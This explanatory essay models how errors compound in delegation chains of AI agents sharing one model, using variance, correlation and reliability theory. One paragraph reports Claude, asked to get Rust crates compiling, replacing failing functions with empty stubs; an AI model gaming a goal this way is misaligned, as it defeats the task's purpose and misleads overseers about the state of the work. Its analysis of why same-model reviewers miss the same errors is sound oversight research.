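# Correlated errors in delegation chains that run the same AI model at every layer

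## Chains of AI agents and the errors made at each layer

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task by taking actions such as searching the web, editing files or running code. An agent can hand part of its task to a second agent, which can hand part of that to a third, forming a delegation chain. Each agent in the chain receives its instruction from the one before and passes on an instruction or a result. Each agent's position is a layer, and n is the number of layers. A same-model chain runs a copy of one model at every layer, with the same weights (the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds). A mixed chain runs two or more different models.

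A task can change a little at every handoff. The simplest way to estimate the total error is to assume that each layer errs independently, so some errors cancel out. Copies of one model may not err independently. If the model tends to read "soon" as "today", a copy one layer down probably does too, and the two errors add up. How much this matters depends on what counts as an error and how similar the layers' errors are. The same two factors determine whether a chain of different models does any better.

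### One instruction, three agents

Suppose a manager writes this to an AI planner:

> Delete old files to cut our storage bill significantly. Keep any file less than 90 days old and all contracts, whatever their age.

The instruction has a goal (a sizeable cut), a limit (90 days) and an exception (contracts). The planner writes a plan for a coordinator, the coordinator turns the plan into an order for a worker, and the worker deletes files. So n is 3, and only the planner receives the manager's own words.

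In Claude Code, a programming tool that runs on Claude models, a helper agent, or "subagent", normally starts with none of the conversation that led to it. It works from a message in which the parent agent summarises the task. Anthropic, which makes the tool, advises users who need a particular rule to reach a subagent to have it restated in that message. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks, the written brief is likewise the only context a subagent gets, and the main agent can't watch the subagent at work. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists "semantic drift in sequential handoffs" among its fifteen risks.

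Some text bypasses the chain. A Claude Code user can keep standing instructions in a file that most subagents load directly, and a 90-day rule in that file would reach the worker in its original wording. A fork, which is a kind of subagent, inherits the whole conversation. The storage example assumes neither a rule in that file nor a fork.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that current models mostly comply with a request that looks odd, rather than ask about it, unless it triggers a hard safety rule. In a chain from A to B to C, they argue, a small mismatch of intent therefore passes down the chain unchallenged. Their argument concerns how models behave after training and does not rest on a measured rate, but it fits the set-up above, where the coordinator has nothing to compare the plan with.

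### Same-model chains in use

Claude Code can produce same-model chains by default. A subagent that a user defines runs on the model of the conversation that starts it unless the user names another, and a nested subagent runs on its parent's model. Nesting can go three layers below the main conversation, so these defaults can produce same-model chains of up to four layers. There are a few built-in exceptions. For example, with some types of account, a main conversation on Claude Fable gets a code-searching subagent on Claude Opus. In an older version of Anthropic's documentation, subagents with no named model ran on Claude Sonnet, so a main conversation on Opus got a mixed chain by default.

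Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar rule. According to OpenAI's *Subagents* guide, a custom subagent uses the parent's model unless the user names another. Codex allows only one layer below the main session unless the user raises the limit. Some set-ups mix models on purpose, as in the guide's examples, which assign different OpenAI models to different subagents. Others mix them by accident. Subagents in Cursor, a third coding tool, also inherit the parent's model by default, but the forum thread *Subagents are spawned with old models (opus 4.5, sonnet 4.5)* describes a case where they ran on old models because their definition files still named them.

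Defaults are weak evidence of how many chains people run on one model throughout. One large example is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes about 50 automated workflows that ran over 11 days in May, with up to 64 Claude agents at a time. Implementer agents wrote the code, at least two reviewer agents per implementer looked for faults, and a fixer agent applied the corrections. All of them were Claude, running in separate contexts. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for "much of" the work, so it is safer to say that the agents ran mostly on one model.

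For part of that project, Sumner spent about three hours talking with Claude about how patterns in the Zig code should map onto Rust. Claude wrote the discussion up as a guide, which implementers then followed to port 1,448 files. Sumner and some agents checked the guide first, which was sensible because a mistake in it could have reached every implementer. In another part of the project, Sumner set the goal "let's get all the crates to compile" (crates are Rust's units of code), and Claude replaced the functions that failed to compile with empty stubs. This met the literal goal but defeated its purpose. Sumner added a rule for the reviewers, and the stubbing stopped within a few hours. He doesn't say how many copies of Claude had done it, so we can't tell how widespread the error was.

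### Restating and splitting

In most of the Bun work, the workflows split a huge job into files and error lists and gave each agent a different piece. Delegation by splitting behaves differently from delegation by restating, where an instruction passes down a line and each layer rewrites all of it for the next.

In the storage example, the planner and coordinator each restate the instructions they receive. The coordinator would be splitting the task if it sent one worker to the marketing drive and another to the engineering drive. A worker that misread its order would then damage only its own drive, whereas a planner that misreads the manager damages the work of every agent below it.

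In practice the two are mixed, because every subtask still needs the shared conditions. Both workers need the lines about the 90 days and the contracts, so the coordinator repeats them in each order even while it divides up the drives. If the planner dropped the contracts line, both orders lack it. If the orders are correct but both workers are copies of a model that treats only signed PDFs as contracts, both drives lose their unsigned drafts. Tomašev and colleagues add that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work, and in this example each worker receives the authority to delete files.

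The distinction between restating a task and splitting it affects how to interpret the evidence. How error grows with the length of a chain is a question about restating. Splitting looks more like several models answering questions side by side, the situation researchers have measured most.

### Three ways of counting error

"A sizeable cut" is vague, so a restatement can ask for more or less deletion than the manager meant. For example, the planner might write "cut as deep as you can", and the coordinator might restate that as "remove what is clearly useless". The coordinator's change offsets the planner's, so the worker may delete about as much as the manager wanted. A deviation like this, with a direction that a later deviation can reverse, is a signed error. Its typical size per layer is σ.

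If the planner leaves out the line about contracts, the coordinator never sees it and is very unlikely to invent it. Likewise, if the planner changes 90 days to 30, the coordinator might change the figure again but is very unlikely to change it back to 90. Losses like these, which later layers can't undo by chance, are one-sided damage.

The port of Bun from Zig to Rust provides a real example. Certain memory blocks held 2,048 entries in the Zig code but 64 in the Rust version, where a comment described the value as a placeholder until a later phase supplied the proper one. The placeholder stayed in the code, which reduced the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit. According to Sumner, two reviewer agents had gone over every line.

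Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of loss directly in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. In their experiment, a reviewer correctly identifies a blocker, such as a missing security approval, and a separate step writes the handoff. An executor that sees the handoff but not the full policy then chooses an action. The blocker survived every time the handoff carried it over in full. In one comparison, even light summarising weakened it in 25% of 48 cases. Often the handoff still mentioned the blocker but no longer presented it as binding, as when a required approval became "a formality". When the researchers restored the full description to a set of degraded handoffs, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero.

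Many of these handoffs came with built-in pressure, such as a deadline or an existing plan, so the percentages aren't rates to expect in ordinary work. The experiment is still good evidence that a single handoff can do one-sided damage. It provides no evidence about how the damage grows with n, because one model response simulated all the stages in the "multi-hop" versions.

The last measure is whether the whole chain succeeded, meaning that the worker made a sizeable cut, spared everything under 90 days and kept the contracts. This result may not match the other two measures. The planner's push and the coordinator's push can cancel exactly, but the chain still fails if the worker deletes a contract. The chain can also succeed after the instruction to keep contracts is lost, if the drive holds no contracts. Similarly, in the light-summary condition of Sun and colleagues, a quarter of the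 handoffs weakened the blocker, but the executor never took the forbidden action.

### Variance and correlation

Checking whether signed errors cancel requires looking at many tasks. The table gives invented scores for five. Each score records how much more (+) or less (−) forceful a layer's text is than the text the layer received. Coordinators X and Y are alternatives for the second layer.

| Task | Planner | Coordinator X | Coordinator Y |
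|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the storage bill | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| Reduce travel costs | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| Clear the support backlog | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| Close unused accounts | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Shorten meetings | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Each column's mean is its sum divided by five, which is 0 for all three. No agent leans either way on average, but each is off on four tasks out of five. Variance measures the size of these errors as the average squared distance from the mean. For the planner it is (4 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 0)/5 = 2, and the coordinators have the same variance. The square root of the variance, about 1.4, is σ.

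Covariance measures whether two columns move together. To calculate it, we multiply the planner's deviation from its mean by the coordinator's for each task, then average the products. A product is positive when both deviate in the same direction and negative when they deviate in opposite directions. The covariance is (2 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 0)/5 = 1.8 with X and (−2 − 2 + 0 + 4 + 0)/5 = 0 with Y.

Covariance depends on the size of the errors, so it is hard to compare across cases. Dividing it by the product of the two σ's gives the correlation, ρ, which does not depend on size. For the planner and X, ρ is 1.8/2 = 0.9, and for the planner and Y it is 0. A value of 1 means that the errors are identical up to scale. Negative values, which can go down to −1, would mean that the second layer's errors tend to go in the opposite direction to the first's.

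Y makes exactly the planner's mistake on the unused accounts, yet its errors have zero correlation with the planner's. One shared mistake therefore doesn't establish that two layers err together. Correlation also misses a constant bias. If two agents both push too hard by one point on every task, their errors have a mean of 1 and no variance, so their correlation is undefined, but the errors still add up at every layer.

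The relevant quantity for a chain is the sum of the two layers' errors. With Y, the sum has a variance of 4, which is the planner's 2 plus the coordinator's 2. With X, the variance is 7.6. The extra 3.6 is twice the covariance between the two errors, and this term changes how error grows in longer chains.

### Why the layers look independent

People often assume Coordinator Y without saying so. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) give the loss after n agents as 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the share each agent loses. A loss of 3% per agent becomes about 14.1% after five agents and 26.3% after ten. They call this a conceptual model, and it's reasonable as a first estimate. But the formula is correct only if every agent that receives an intact instruction has the same chance of damaging it, whatever the instruction is.

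Two facts support the assumption. First, the agents have separate contexts, so the worker can't pick up a bad idea from the planner's reasoning unless the idea gets into the message. Second, language models generate text by random sampling. The model computes probabilities for the next piece of text and the software draws one, so two runs on the same input usually differ. A planner run twice may drop the contracts line once and keep it once, and within a single task that difference is due to chance.

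The copies share the same probabilities. If a model presses too hard on cost-cutting and too softly on anything involving user accounts, two copies with separate contexts and separate random draws will vary independently on each task, but around the same wrong point. The model's average error over repeated tries at one task is its task-specific bias, which separate contexts and random sampling don't change. This bias can be large on each task and still average to zero over many tasks, as the planner's errors do in the table.

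None of this proves that ρ is high in a chain. The coordinator has a different role from the planner and reads the planner's output instead of the manager's request, so its bias may differ even with identical weights. A model that tones down whatever it reads could bring an exaggerated plan closer to what the manager meant. Measuring ρ for a given chain would require running the chain on many tasks, scoring each layer against the text it received, and computing ρ as above. Researchers have more often asked two models the same question and compared their mistakes. That is easier, but it leaves out the handoff, so the result could be too high or too low for two layers of a chain.

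## How correlated errors change growth from square-root to linear

With two layers, correlation adds a single covariance term to the variance of the total error. A longer chain has one such term for every pair of layers, which makes 45 terms for ten layers and 4,950 for a hundred. The number of terms grows roughly with the square of the chain's length, so even a weak correlation can account for most of the variance if the chain is long enough.

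### Adding up n errors

In a chain of n layers, we score each layer's signed error against the text it received. If later layers carry earlier deviations along unchanged, the total error at the end is the sum of the n errors. We assume for now that each error averages zero across tasks, all have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two layers have the same correlation ρ.

The variance of the total is then the average of its square. Squaring a sum of n errors gives n squared terms, which average σ² each, and n(n − 1) cross terms, which average ρσ² each. Together they come to

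nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For the planner and Coordinator X in the earlier table, n is 2, σ² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, so the variance is 2 × 2 × 1.9 = 7.6, as before.

The typical total error is the square root of this variance. At ρ = 0 it is √n·σ, so a chain four times as long has only twice the error, because independent errors partly cancel. At ρ = 1 the bracket equals n and the typical total error is n·σ, because the layers all err in the same direction on any given task and nothing cancels. The table gives the typical total error for these two limits and three illustrative values of ρ between them.

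| ρ | 2 layers | 4 layers | 10 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4σ | 2.0σ | 3.2σ | 10σ |
| 0.1 | 1.5σ | 2.3σ | 4.4σ | 33σ |
| 0.5 | 1.7σ | 3.2σ | 7.4σ | 71σ |
| 0.87 | 1.9σ | 3.8σ | 9.4σ | 93σ |
| 1 | 2.0σ | 4.0σ | 10σ | 100σ |

Claude Code allows at most four layers of nesting. At that depth, full correlation makes the error only twice as large as it would be if the layers' errors were independent, compared with ten times as large at a hundred layers.

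The growth changes gradually from square-root to linear. The layers' own variances contribute nσ² to the total variance, and the covariances contribute n(n − 1)ρσ². The two contributions are equal when n = 1 + 1/ρ, which is 11 layers at ρ = 0.1, 3 layers at ρ = 0.5, and just over 2 at ρ = 0.87. Well beyond this length, the typical error is close to n·σ·√ρ, so it grows linearly with n. The slope is proportional to the square root of ρ, so even a correlation of 0.1 gives 0.32σ per layer, almost a third of the slope at full correlation.

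Negative correlation would help, but a long chain can have only a little of it. The variance of the total error can't be negative, so ρ can't go below −1/(n − 1). That limit is −1 for two layers, whose errors can then cancel completely, and about −0.11 for ten. Three or more layers can't all err in opposite directions, because if B errs in the opposite direction to A, and C errs in the opposite direction to B, then A and C err in the same direction.

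The formula assumes that each layer passes on the deviations it receives. If the model also presses too hard by μ on every task, that adds nμ to the total, whatever ρ is. The formula doesn't cover losses that later layers can't undo, such as the dropped contracts line, which need a different calculation.

Some indirect evidence supports that last assumption. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) passed task briefs down chains of copies of a small model and replaced a person's name with a wrong one after the third handoff. The wrong name survived three more handoffs in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the message format. A name is a fixed fact, so the result may not hold for something that varies by degree, such as how forceful an instruction is.

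### Shared bias and fresh noise

Errors from copies of one model are likely to be correlated at every distance along the chain because the copies share a bias on each task. Each layer's error on a given task can be written as b plus noise, where b is the shared, task-specific bias and the noise is that layer's own sampling error. Over many tasks, b has variance s² and the noise has variance v². The two are uncorrelated, so the variance of each layer's error is σ² = s² + v².

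Two layers on the same task have b in common and nothing else, so the covariance of their errors is s². Dividing by σ² gives

ρ = s²/(s² + v²)

In this model, ρ is the share of a layer's error variance that comes from the task-specific bias. If the bias and sampling each contribute half the variance, ρ is 0.5.

The total error on one task is n·b plus the sum of n separate noise terms. Its variance over tasks is n²s² + nv², which is the equal-correlation formula in other symbols. The bias part of the error grows as n, while the noise part grows as √n.

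For example, we can treat the planner's invented scores from the earlier table as task-specific biases. They range from +2 for the storage bill to −2 for unused accounts, with a variance of 2. If we add noise with a variance of 0.5, ρ is 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8.

Suppose each task now passes through ten copies with the same biases. The storage instruction ends up 20 points too forceful on average, and the one about unused accounts ends up 20 points too mild. Noise typically moves each result by only about 2.2 points. The instruction about meetings has no bias, so only noise moves it. Averaged over the five tasks, the drift is still zero. Someone who averaged the model's signed errors over a large set of tasks would therefore conclude that it was unbiased, even though it is biased on four tasks out of five.

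An instruction can't become more forceful forever, and drift under repeated rewriting can level off, so linear growth describes only the layers before that happens.

The split also shows why a lower ρ isn't always better. Suppose s² and v² are both 1. Then ρ is 0.5, and the variance of the total after ten layers is 100 + 10 = 110. Removing all the sampling noise raises ρ to 1 but lowers the variance to 100. Adding randomness to each layer would lower ρ but raise the variance. Reducing the variance substantially would take a smaller task-specific bias, or biases at different layers that don't all push in the same direction.

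In principle, s² and v² are easy to estimate for a single layer by running it many times on each of many tasks. The variance within each task gives v², and the variance of the task averages gives s², after a small correction for the noise left in those averages. But some of the planner's bias may come from its role, and that part would recur whenever the planner runs but not in the coordinator. An estimate from repeated planner runs would include it in the shared bias, although it behaves more like noise along the chain, so the estimate can overstate ρ between layers.

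### Correlation that fades along the chain

The equal-correlation formula assumes that the errors of layers 1 and 10 are as correlated as those of layers 1 and 2. That fits a bias built into the weights, but some sources of correlation fade along the chain. For example, the planner might use an odd phrase that pushes the coordinator's error in the same direction as its own, and the phrase might disappear a few rewrites later. Errors from that source would then be correlated only between nearby layers.

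A simple version has correlation φ between neighbours, φ² between layers two apart, φ³ between layers three apart, and so on. Take a layer in the middle of a long chain. Its correlations with all the layers below it add up to φ + φ² + φ³ + …, which is φ/(1 − φ), and the layers above it contribute the same again. In the variance formula, 2φ/(1 − φ) takes the place of (n − 1)ρ. It doesn't grow with n, so for long chains the variance tends to

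nσ²[1 + 2φ/(1 − φ)] = nσ²(1 + φ)/(1 − φ)

The typical error still grows as √n, but with a larger constant. At φ = 0.5, the variance is 3 times what it would be if the errors were independent, and the typical error is 1.7 times as large. At φ = 0.9, the factors are 19 and 4.4.

Those are the limits for long chains. The next table compares the exact typical error when correlation fades with distance between layers and when it is the same for every pair of layers.

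| Correlation between neighbours | Further apart | 2 layers | 10 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | fades | 1.7σ | 5.1σ | 17σ |
| 0.5 | stays at 0.5 | 1.7σ | 7.4σ | 71σ |
| 0.9 | fades | 1.9σ | 8.5σ | 41σ |
| 0.9 | stays at 0.9 | 1.9σ | 9.5σ | 95σ |

Measuring only neighbouring layers can't distinguish the two patterns, and at a correlation of 0.9 even a ten-layer chain barely distinguishes them. Telling them apart would require comparing layers that are far apart, such as the first and ninth.

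Error grows linearly only if some correlation persists down the whole chain, but that correlation can be small. Suppose most of the correlation fades with distance, leaving 0.05 between every pair of layers. Over a hundred layers, this adds 100 × 99 × 0.05σ² = 495σ² to the variance of the total error, about five times the 100σ² from the layers' own variances.

The shared weights in a same-model chain are a natural source of such a component, but they don't guarantee one, because the text each layer reads changes on the way down. If a model exaggerates mild instructions and softens strong ones, its bias could change sign partway along the chain, and the correlation between errors at distant layers would be weak or even negative.

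### The same arithmetic in measurement

Scientists who combine measurements have long dealt with this problem. Their standard reference is *Evaluation of measurement data: Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2008), published by JCGM, an international committee on measurement standards. Clause 5.2.2 of the Guide gives the general formula for correlated inputs and the special case in which every correlation is +1. In that case, the combined uncertainty is a linear sum of the separate uncertainties, rather than the square root of the sum of their squares.

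In the clause's worked example, someone calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohms, and wires them in series to make 10,000 ohms. The comparisons themselves add negligible uncertainty. If the standard is off, all ten resistors are off in the same direction, so the uncertainty of the total is 10 × 0.1 = 1 ohm. Treating the ten as independent would give 0.32 ohms, which the Guide marks as incorrect. These two results are the 10σ and 3.2σ in the first table, with σ equal to 0.1 ohms.

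A few clauses later, JCGM gives the usual causes of such correlation as a shared instrument, a shared physical standard or shared reference data. It also describes how to remove the correlation. If one thermometer supplies the correction for two temperatures, the analyst can list the thermometer's calibration as a separate input, which leaves the remaining errors uncorrelated. Separating b from the noise does the same for a chain. The shared uncertainty remains, but it appears as a single term with a weight of n.

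The Guide's general formula also weights each input by how strongly it affects the result, and these weights can be negative. For the resistors, every weight is +1. If the result depended on the difference between two resistors, their shared error would cancel. In a delegation chain, the weight is the fraction of a layer's error that remains in the final output. The derivation above set every weight to 1 for simplicity. That may be too high for early layers if later layers partly correct their errors.

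### The same arithmetic in rounding

Rounding in a computer resembles a delegation chain more closely, because each step works on the result of the previous one. A computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits, so it must round most results. The traditional analysis assumes the worst case, in which all n rounding errors have the maximum relative size, u, and the same direction. The accumulated error can then reach nu/(1 − nu), which is about nu when nu is small.

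Numerical analysts have long used a rule of thumb that replaces n with √n in rounding error bounds. Higham and Mary turned it into a theorem in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis* (2019). If the rounding errors are independent and average zero, the accumulated relative error stays below roughly λ√n·u with a probability of at least 1 − 2exp(−λ²(1 − u)²/2). Setting λ = 3 gives a probability of about 98%.

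They then tested the theorem on inner products, which multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results. They filled the lists with random numbers between 0 and 1 and made 100 runs at each of 50 lengths. The error grew as √n, and the bound with λ = 1 held in all but one of the 5,000 runs. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026), which is about testing programs for graphics chips, also describes √n as a far better match for observed errors than n.

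The √n prediction usually works even though ordinary rounding involves no chance and Higham and Mary say their assumptions aren't always realistic. That is a point in favour of assuming independence. Copies of a model aren't strictly independent, but this doesn't by itself rule out √n growth. The growth rate depends on whether the errors have a common direction, and Higham and Mary found two situations in which rounding errors do.

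In one experiment, each list contained a single repeated number, so every step added the same amount to the running total. Between one power of two and the next, the stored numbers are evenly spaced, so each addition produces the same rounding error and the accumulated error grows linearly. When the running total passes a power of two, the rounding error changes. If it keeps its sign, the accumulated error keeps growing. If the sign flips, the accumulated error shrinks to zero and then grows in the opposite direction. Despite these reversals, the error grew faster than √n overall.

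This rounding example is the most like a same-model chain, because the same operation repeatedly acts on nearly the same input and makes the same error each time. It also shows how a bias can reverse once the input has changed enough. Higham and Mary point to a report from the 1940s of the same effect on ENIAC, an early electronic computer, where successive rounding errors reinforced each other.

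In the other situation, the lists held 100 million random numbers between 0 and 1. After about a million steps, the running total was so large that many additions were too small to change its stored value. The rounding errors then averaged less than zero, so they accumulated in one direction, like the μ that adds nμ to a chain's total, and the accumulated error outgrew the √n bound. *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024) states more generally that the zero-average assumption may not hold in practice.

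Later work found that errors can grow as √n without full independence, as long as each error averages zero given all the errors before it, a condition called mean independence. Connolly, Higham and Mary proved in *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis* that stochastic rounding always meets this condition. Stochastic rounding picks the nearest available number above or below at random, with the closer one more likely. If only whole numbers were available, 2.3 would become 2 with 70% probability and 3 with 30% probability, which averages 2.3. With this method the √n bound holds unconditionally, according to *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021), whereas for ordinary rounding it remains a rule of thumb.

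Choosing words at random doesn't give language models the same benefit. Stochastic rounding sets its probabilities so that the average result is the exact value. With a language model, once the task is fixed, the next layer's expected error is b rather than zero, so the condition for √n growth fails.

### A bound for sequences of tool calls

Zeng cites an attempt to prove a limit on error accumulation for language models. In *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) study one agent that makes T calls to outside tools, such as a search over a set of facts. They score each response for distortion, from 0 (a perfect match with the correct facts) to 1, and add up the scores. Their main result is that, with high probability, the total stays within a distance proportional to √T of its expected value.

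The proof covers influence between steps that fades geometrically or is cut off by a reset, but not influence that persists at full strength. To define the fading, Fan and colleagues compare two runs that are identical up to some step and then diverge. Two steps after the last one they share, their distortions may differ by at most α, a constant no greater than 1. That limit is then multiplied by β at every step, and β must be below 1. (If one response can influence several later queries, β times the number of those queries must be below 1.) In the reset case, the agent goes back to an authoritative source every m steps, after which the earlier difference has no effect.

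As with fading correlation, dependence enlarges the constant, but the permitted deviation still grows as √T. With α = 1 and β = 0.7, the deviation is 4.3 times what it would be without dependence, which makes the guarantee very loose. For ten calls at 95% confidence, it allows the total to exceed its expected value by 33, although ten scores between 0 and 1 can't add up to more than 10. With these settings, it places no real limit on the total until T passes about 112. The experiments ran to at most 60 calls, and Fan and colleagues compared the results with a tighter limit, calibrated to geometric fading.

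In those experiments the total distortion grew linearly, by about 0.5 per call. After ten calls it averaged 5.26 for Qwen2-7B and 4.92 for Llama-3-8B, both small models. Distortion can't be negative here, so later steps couldn't cancel earlier ones. The √T in the theorem refers only to how far a run strays from this rising line. The scoring itself prevents exponential growth in the total, since T scores of at most 1 can't add up to more than T, although Fan and colleagues present their result as ruling it out.

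The theorem gives no useful limit on the error from a task-specific bias. If the task is fixed, the bias is part of the expected total, which the theorem limits only trivially. If the task varies from run to run, two runs with different tasks can differ at every later step by an amount that never fades, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The experiments also can't settle whether influence fades in real chains, because the researchers themselves set the probability that each new query built on earlier ones. They normally set it to 0.7, and the fading rate they estimated from the results was 0.68 to 0.71.

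They advise returning to an authoritative source about every nine steps, the point at which influence falls below 5% when β is 0.7. The number depends on β, but the idea also applies to delegation. If every m-th layer reads the manager's original request as well as the latest restatement, and works from the original, the signed error accumulated so far drops out. That layer still reads the request with the model's usual bias, so some drift remains, but it stays below about m·b instead of growing to n·b.

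## Which failures correlation makes worse and which it makes rarer

The square-root law holds only because signed errors can cancel. One-sided damage, such as a dropped contracts line, only builds up.

Suppose each layer makes a damaging error on 10% of tasks. A chain of ten layers then makes one such error per task on average. In general, a chain of n layers, each with error rate p, averages np errors per task. This holds at any correlation, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the terms are correlated.

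Linear growth of damage therefore doesn't prove that the layers make correlated errors. Total distortion grew linearly in Fan and colleagues' experiments with tool calls, but unrelated errors of the same average size would have produced the same line.

Only one layer can actually drop the contracts line, because the layers below it never receive the line. The error count therefore includes every layer that would have damaged an intact instruction, even if an earlier layer had already damaged it.

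Correlation changes how errors are spread across tasks. Let ρ be the correlation between any two layers' scores, where a layer scores 1 on a task if it makes an error and 0 otherwise. With ten layers that each have a 10% error rate, the mean is 1 error per task whether or not the layers are correlated. By the formula for the variance of a sum, the standard deviation is 0.95 errors if the layers are independent and 2.2 if ρ is 0.5.

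### More chains with no error at all

If the layers are independent, the chance that all ten avoid an error is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. For the correlated case, suppose the error rate q varies between tasks, but on any given task each layer errs independently with probability q. The layers' errors are then correlated across tasks because the layers share q, and ρ equals the variance of q divided by p(1 − p).

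A convenient choice for q is a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters. An average rate of 10% and a ρ of 0.5 require parameters of 0.1 and 0.9. About 62% of tasks then have an error rate below 1%, while about 8% have a rate above 50%. The chance of an error-free chain is

(0.9/1) × (1.9/2) × (2.9/3) × … × (9.9/10) = 0.74

So 74% of chains have no errors, compared with 35% if errors were independent, although the expected number of errors per chain is still 1. The table shows the same calculation for other chain lengths.

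| Layers | Expected errors | Error-free chains, independent | Error-free chains, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 81% | 86% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 66% | 81% |
| 10 | 1 | 35% | 74% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.003% | 59% |

The increase follows from Jensen's inequality, a result about averages of curved functions. As q rises, the chance of an error-free chain, (1 − q)ⁿ, falls steeply and then flattens out. With ten layers, lowering q from 10% to 0 raises that chance from 35% to 100%, a gain of 65 points. Raising q from 10% to 20% lowers it to 11%, a loss of only 24 points. So if half the tasks have a rate of 0 and the other half 20%, the average rate is still 10%, but 55% of chains are error-free. In symbols, with E for the average over tasks,

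E[(1 − q)ⁿ] ≥ (1 − E[q])ⁿ

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI agents, applies the same inequality to repeated runs of one agent. It recommends treating a large gap between the two sides as a warning that the runs aren't independent.

The 74% depends on the beta distribution, because p and ρ alone don't determine the result. If about 82% of tasks have an error rate of 0 and the rest have 55%, p is still 10% and ρ is still 0.5, but 82% of chains are error-free. If all layers err on the same 5% or so of tasks and each has a 5% error rate on the rest, 57% of chains are error-free. Those are the two extremes for this model, and both are well above 35%.

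### Signs of clustering in real runs

A ρ of 0.5 is plausible for copies of one model working side by side. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times per question on two question sets. GAIA requires several steps and often tools, and FRAMES requires combining facts from several documents. They measured the share of the variance in scores that came from differences between questions, which is ρ for two runs of the same agent. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES. The lowest value came from GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, where it was right only 6.6% of the time.

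Clustering can greatly raise the chance of an unbroken run of successes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, passed 58.31% of single attempts. If attempts were independent, its chance of passing 20 in a row would be about 0.002% (calculated), but the estimate from the actual results was 46.89%.

Those attempts all started from the same task, whereas each layer of a chain starts from the previous layer's output. The experiment in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) is closer to a chain. A model edited a document and then reversed the edit, each time in a fresh session, and the next round trip started from the result. The researchers recorded a critical failure when one round trip lowered the document's similarity to the original by at least 10 points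 on a 100-point scale.

With Claude 4.6 Opus, 13.7% of runs had a critical failure in the first round trip, and 49.7% had at least one by the tenth. If every round trip had independently carried the same risk as the first, about 23% of runs would have had no critical failure in ten round trips (calculated), but 50% had none. Among runs that had not yet had a critical failure, the risk averaged about 2% per round trip over the last three.

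The beta example has the same pattern. The first layer errs on 10% of tasks, the second on 5% of the tasks that the first handled correctly, and the tenth on 1% of the tasks that the first nine all handled correctly. The error rate falls because most of the hard tasks have already failed at an earlier layer, not because the later layers are better.

The risk may also actually fall as the work goes on. In the relays, for example, later round trips often repeated earlier edits, and an edit that has worked once may be likely to work again. The same ambiguity arises with single agents. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord showed that equal, independent risks on each subtask make success fall exponentially with the length of a task. He later concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that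 success curves drawn across many tasks can't distinguish a declining risk within each task from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, though repeated runs of the same task can.

### Layers that have to catch an error

A reviewer's job is different, because an error gets through a panel only if every reviewer misses it. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If they are independent, all three miss 0.2³, or 0.8%. If they are copies of one model, with a beta-distributed miss rate and a ρ of 0.5, all three miss

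(0.2/1) × (1.2/2) × (2.2/3) = 0.088

or 8.8%, which is 11 times as many. This is Jensen's inequality again, now applied to q³. The errors that are hard for one copy to see are hard for the others too, so extra copies add much less than they seem to.

| Reviewers | Errors all of them miss, independent | Errors all of them miss, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 8.8% |
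| 5 | 0.03% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 3.4% |

In this calculation, ten copies of one model do only slightly better than two independent reviewers.

Correlation reduces the share of sound work that the same panel objects to. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of sound work, three independent reviewers pass 73% of it without objection. With a ρ of 0.5 they pass 83%, because their false alarms fall more often on the same work.

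### The general result

Esary, Proschan and Walkup proved the direction of the mistake for any number of components in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (1966), a report for Boeing. They published the theory in *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967).

Association is a strong form of positive correlation. It is defined using scores that depend on which components work and never fall when one more component works. The components are associated if every two such scores have a covariance of at least zero. Independent components meet this condition, and so do components that always work or fail together. With two components, the condition only requires that their covariance isn't negative, but with three or more, a positive correlation between each pair isn't enough.

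Now let X₁ to Xₙ each be 1 if that component works and 0 if it fails. Neither X₁ nor the product of all the others ever falls when one more component works, so their covariance is at least zero. The chance that all n work is therefore at least the chance that X₁ is 1 times the chance that all the others work. Repeating the step for each remaining component gives

P(all work) ≥ P(X₁ = 1) × P(X₂ = 1) × … × P(Xₙ = 1)

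Components that are associated in working are also associated in failing, so the same argument gives

P(all fail) ≥ P(X₁ = 0) × P(X₂ = 0) × … × P(Xₙ = 0)

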